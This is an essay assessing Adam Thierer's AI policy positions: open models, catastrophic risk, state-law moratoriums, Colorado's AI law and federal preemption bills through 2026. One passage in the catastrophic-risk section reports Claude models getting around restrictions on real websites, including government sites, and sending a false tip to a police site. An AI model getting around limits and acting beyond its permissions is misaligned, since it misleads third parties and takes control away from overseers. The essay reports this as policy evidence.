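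In copyright, the remedies can be slow even when the people affected do know. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty complained that the task force was content to let lawsuits over AI training data take years. Meanwhile, AI companies would build an industry on the disputed material. By the time a court rules, it may be impractical to undo what they have done.

Thierer can reply, as he does about the early internet, that foresight is also unreliable. He can also say that an impact assessment finds only the problems its authors think to look for. These are good reasons to keep early requirements modest, but they don't show that Congress should impose none, particularly for systems that make hidden decisions about people.

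His principles also weaken the remedies he prefers. He wants courts to compensate people after an AI system injures them, but he also wants Congress to extend Section 230 to generative AI, because he fears "a flood of litigation". Some of those suits would be frivolous, but others would be the claims that are supposed to replace advance regulation. If Congress granted the extension, it would have to decide which claims to allow, and Thierer's ten principles give no guidance on that choice.

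### Open models

Thierer was "extraordinarily pleased" with the report's treatment of open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The task force found that such models encourage innovation and competition, and that there was "currently limited evidence" for restricting them. It recommended further study of whether they could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

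He also praised a Biden administration report that examined marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do without it. He noted that conservatives disagree about open models. Some see them as a threat to national security, while others see them as competition for the large technology companies they distrust.

The case for openness is strong for most models, since small firms and researchers can use open models without paying a large company or asking its permission. But recalls, one of Thierer's main remedies, do not work on open models, because the developer cannot take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Mowshowitz concludes that open models at the frontier are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

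American restrictions would not remove the danger either. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a month after the House report. Thierer's colleague Mark Dalton argues in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) that American fear of open models is helping China gain ground. Both sides have a point. The task force limited its finding with the word "currently", so it described the evidence in late 2024 and could not settle the question for the more capable models that followed.

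### Catastrophic risk

Thierer had told Frazier that fears of catastrophe from AI were merely hypothetical. He blamed those fears for SB 1047, a California bill to control the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that September. He also admitted that the House report left much about AI safety ambiguous. Two pieces of evidence from 2026 conflict on whether he was right to dismiss the fears of catastrophe.

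The first came from the developer Anthropic, which reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police marked the tip as spam and called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

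The incidents show that AI models sometimes evade limits in the real world, which is one of the steps in the scenarios Thierer compared to science fiction. Nobody was seriously hurt, so they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. They also expose a practical weakness in acting after the fact, which depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to its source. Here that took two months, even though the developer was running the model itself.

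The second piece of evidence supports Thierer. One common fear is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Advocates of regulation had often inferred the danger from written tests, but the trial shows that good written answers may not be enough for success in the laboratory.

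The trial does not rule out the danger, because with 153 participants it can miss a moderate effect. The researchers used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Overall, the evidence supports Thierer's doubts about some specific predictions from 2023, but not his claim that the whole concern lacked any basis.

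By 2026 a Republican White House was taking the concern seriously. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, describes reports that the president's team was considering reviewing AI models before release because capable systems might harm vulnerable computer networks. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said a process like the FDA's might be necessary. Thierer had ridiculed the comparison to the FDA after it came up at the 2023 hearing.

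Thierer has continued to oppose government control of frontier models. In June 2026, after the takedown of an Anthropic model, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, criticized an "escalation of government intervention". They addressed their criticism even to readers who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Two months later, in the R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), he joined a discussion of what role government should play in setting the pace of AI, at a time when employees at several leading AI companies were asking government to do more. His objection to improvised intervention is reasonable whether or not the danger is real, so it is not evidence against the danger.

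One can defend sectoral regulation without making that claim. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone. On that view, a hospital or power company has to protect itself against AI whatever rules Congress sets for developers, and Congress still has to decide what those rules should be.

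## The federal framework Thierer wants, and the dispute over state laws

The House task force left the question of state AI laws to a study, and most of its members showed little enthusiasm when Thierer urged a federal ceiling on such laws. By then he had proposed a broader measure. On 29 May 2024, twelve days after Colorado's governor signed the first comprehensive state AI law, he called for a "learning period" moratorium in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Congress would pause new AI-specific regulation, both state and federal, while existing law stayed in force. Six days later Thierer presented the proposal to the Joint Economic Committee.

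### What the moratorium would do

The moratorium would block four things:

- a new general-purpose AI regulator
- new licensing schemes
- "open-ended algorithmic liability"
- confusing state and local rules that interfere with a competitive national market

Under Thierer's framework, laws on civil rights, consumer protection, the environment, intellectual property and national security would still apply to AI. Government could fill gaps in them "as necessary", or use gentler measures such as transparency and education. Thierer would also leave some traditional state subjects to the states, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He admits that this line will be hard to draw because AI affects almost every field. If a national framework proves impossible, he wants the states to agree on similar light-touch rules, perhaps through formal compacts.

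Thierer expects two benefits. Small firms and developers of open models would get time to grow, and lawmakers would learn which problems deserve regulation before writing rules.

The proposal is vague about how this learning would happen. Thierer did not say how long the pause should last or what evidence would end it. Lawmakers could watch for harms during a pause, but with few new American rules in operation, they would have to judge which rules work mostly from Europe's experience or from theory.

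### The precedents

Thierer thinks some of his examples of earlier restraint failed. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 said states could not prohibit any company from offering telecommunications services, and it told the FCC to refrain from regulating in certain cases. Another provision of communications law puts the burden of proof on anyone who opposes a new technology and gives the FCC a year to decide. Thierer says the FCC mostly ignores both that provision and the instruction to refrain.

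Thierer thinks two moratoriums worked better. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of flying people to space.

Both pauses are much narrower than the one he wants for AI. The tax law covers a single, fairly well-defined kind of state action. The space law limits rules meant to protect the people on board, who must accept the risk in writing. Launch companies still need a federal license that protects people on the ground. People rejected by a hiring program have usually not agreed to anything comparable. An AI moratorium would also require someone to decide which state rules are "confusing", and Thierer says the FCC abused that kind of discretion.

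Congress first passed the tax ban for three years and made it permanent in 2016. The space moratorium was originally due to end in 2012 and now runs until 2028. Opponents of an AI moratorium therefore have some reason to doubt that it would be temporary.

### Colorado's law under four federal policies

Colorado's 2024 law illustrates why the kind of federal action matters. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, lending, insurance and school admissions. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take care to avoid discrimination, assess and manage the risks, and tell people about the systems.

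| Federal policy | Effect on the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| A study | None. Colorado could enforce the law while Congress waited for the results. |
| A federal floor | Colorado could keep any duty stricter than the federal minimum, and companies would have to meet both. |
| A federal ceiling | Colorado could not enforce anything stricter than the federal rule on the same subject. |
| Thierer's moratorium | The AI-specific duties would stop, perhaps except in education and insurance. Older discrimination law would still apply. |

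Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant in Denver. She could sue for discrimination under any of the four policies. But under the moratorium, the AI law would not require the employer to assess the software or tell her about it, so she might never learn that she had a claim. Under a ceiling, she would get whatever notice Congress required, if any.

Thierer clearly wanted the moratorium to cover this law. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), sent to a House working group that April, he cited Colorado's law as an example of the kind Congress should consider limiting. He objected to its open-ended terms, the paperwork it required, and what he called the mistaken assumption that AI systems are inherently biased.

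Colorado has since repealed the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The company xAI had sued to block the old law, and the attorney general had agreed to delay enforcement.

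Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavorable, it must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

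This keeps the part of the old law that is most useful to the applicant in Denver. She learns that software scored her and gets a reason, which may be enough for her to decide whether to sue.

Thierer, in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, described the original law as rushed and said it left legislators scrambling to fix their mistakes. Governor Polis supported Thierer's case by warning of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the law, and by backing a multiyear federal moratorium in 2025, as AEI reported. But the repeal can also be used to argue for leaving states alone, since Colorado found and corrected the problem without help from Congress.

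### The case for state action

Defenders of state laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A bad state law binds only one state, and others can learn from it, while Congress may take decades to change a bad federal law that binds the whole country. But a law is an informative experiment only if somebody measures its results, which legislatures often fail to do.

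States have also acted where Congress would not. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. By 2018 every other state had a similar law, but Congress still hadn't passed a general one. Companies had to comply with fifty different laws, but without them most customers would have had no right to be told that their data had been stolen.

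Preemption also risks leaving a gap in regulation. More than 140 organizations, including universities and labor unions, signed an open letter against the moratorium that House Republicans proposed in 2025. They argued that AI companies could cause great social harm without facing consequences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. Amba Kak said in the AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* that the harms to children, workers and privacy were "no longer theoretical". Like Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, she cited social media as a reason not to wait to regulate AI.

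Thierer's own forecasts that Congress won't act strengthen this argument. If he is right, stopping the states from legislating would leave nobody to deal with harms that existing law doesn't cover.

### Interstate commerce and small firms

Thierer answers that one state's experiment can affect the whole country. A developer in Texas does not train a separate model for California, so a California law on how companies build models affects users everywhere. His main example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which he considered a constitutional problem because it would have regulated activity outside the state. He argues that Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce, should not let one state set the rules for the country.

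This is a good answer to Brandeis for laws on developing models. It is much less convincing for laws on using them, such as Colorado's, which mainly protects people seeking jobs, loans or services in Colorado. An employer can follow different hiring rules in different states, as many already do. The constitutional claim is weaker than the policy argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all the affected pigs in other states. Congress could override such laws, but courts often let them stand if it hasn't.

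Thierer also argues that complying with differing state laws is costly. State bills define terms such as "high-risk" and "developer" inconsistently, and many differ on the definition of AI itself. He quotes a venture capital firm's warning that start-ups lack the resources large companies have to deal with these differences, though the firm has an interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups.

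The mechanism is plausible, but Thierer's comments contain no estimate of what it would cost to comply with conflicting state laws. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had not published a quantitative analysis of the costs of its new rules either. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, while Colorado promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

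The concern about start-ups applies more to laws on how AI is used than to laws like SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few small firms can afford to train such models, but a hiring law can reach a company with a handful of engineers. Although the interstate commerce argument is weakest for laws on use, the argument about cost applies most strongly to them.

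Thierer would still leave states some room, noting in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that they could pass new technology-neutral rules. For example, a state could require every employer to explain rejections, whether a manager or a program made the decision. That could protect the applicant in Denver without an AI law, but it would burden many employers that don't use AI.

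### What the bill counts show

Thierer usually cites the number of bills as evidence of the patchwork. In May 2024 he counted over 700 federal and state proposals, more than 100 of them in Congress. In April 2025 he reported over 900 in the first three months of the year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. A few weeks later the figure was over 1,000, and he warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks".

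These numbers overstate the burden, because companies have to comply only with laws, and most bills die in committee. Comparing three months with a full year also exaggerates the growth, since state legislators introduce most of their bills early in the year. The totals also combine very different measures. Thierer's 2023 count included proposals merely to study AI, and Colorado's 2026 bill would count toward such a total even though it made the state's rules lighter.

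The number of laws in force that impose different duties on the same product would be a better measure than these counts. Thierer's comments list conflicting definitions, which is a start, but they do not show how many of the conflicts had become law. He was right that legislators' interest was growing quickly, as the counts show. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning against it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

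### The attempts to override state law

Thierer's plan has run into the same obstacles he predicted for Schumer's. A moratorium on state AI laws may take only a page of text, but it affects every subject those laws cover, so it attracts opponents from all of them.

In his April 2025 comments, Thierer said he would prefer comprehensive preemption, but that it was politically contentious and Congress might not agree on what a federal framework should contain. He offered the moratorium as "a way out of this predicament", since lawmakers might agree to wait even if they could not agree on rules.

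Months later, in May 2025, the House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Kevin Frazier, who had pressed Thierer about catastrophic risk on his podcast, worked with him to explain the ban to the public. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) notes that it would also have applied to cities and counties. The ban adopted only half of Thierer's idea, because it restricted states but not federal regulators.

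On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, though senators disagreed about what AI policy should be. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for children's safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, but she abandoned the compromise and helped lead the effort to strike the provision entirely. Tennessee has many musicians and had passed a law against AI imitations of them.

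Thierer kept making the case for the moratorium in his September 2025 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, citing his own essay that defends it as consistent with American federalism. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states could continue regulating AI unless they lost in court or gave in to the pressure.

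In a July 2026 proposal against state laws it considered ideological, the administration specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework, which Thierer expected Democrats to resist. By June the press was reporting a possible bargain in which large technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow called this a bad deal that the companies should reject. Their position was consistent with Thierer's concern for free speech, but it also shows how hard his goal is to reach,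 because preemption has needed allies who want something in exchange and he objects to much of what they want.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a narrower trade the same month. Their draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. An AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

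This draft comes close to the minimum Thierer set in April 2025, when he said a moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the power and capabilities of frontier models. It follows the distinction between building a model and using one, so it would probably leave most of Colorado's new law in place. At least for catastrophic risk, it also addresses the objection that preemption puts nothing in place of state rules.

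Later proposals for preemption came with more federal regulation. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, adds independent audits for some developers, a requirement Thierer opposes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This blocking power would be close to the licensing that Thierer's moratorium was supposed to prevent.

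None of this became law before the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

The day after the midterm elections, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the new Congress would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House on a comprehensive law. He expected states to pass more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin regulating robots. He also expected harsher state and local moratoriums on data centers.

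Londono (2026) was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He pointed out that Democrats who want strict regulation will face a president who can veto it, and he thought this could push both sides toward a light-touch law. That requires each party to prefer a compromise to no law, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one since 2025. Colorado's new rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress begins.
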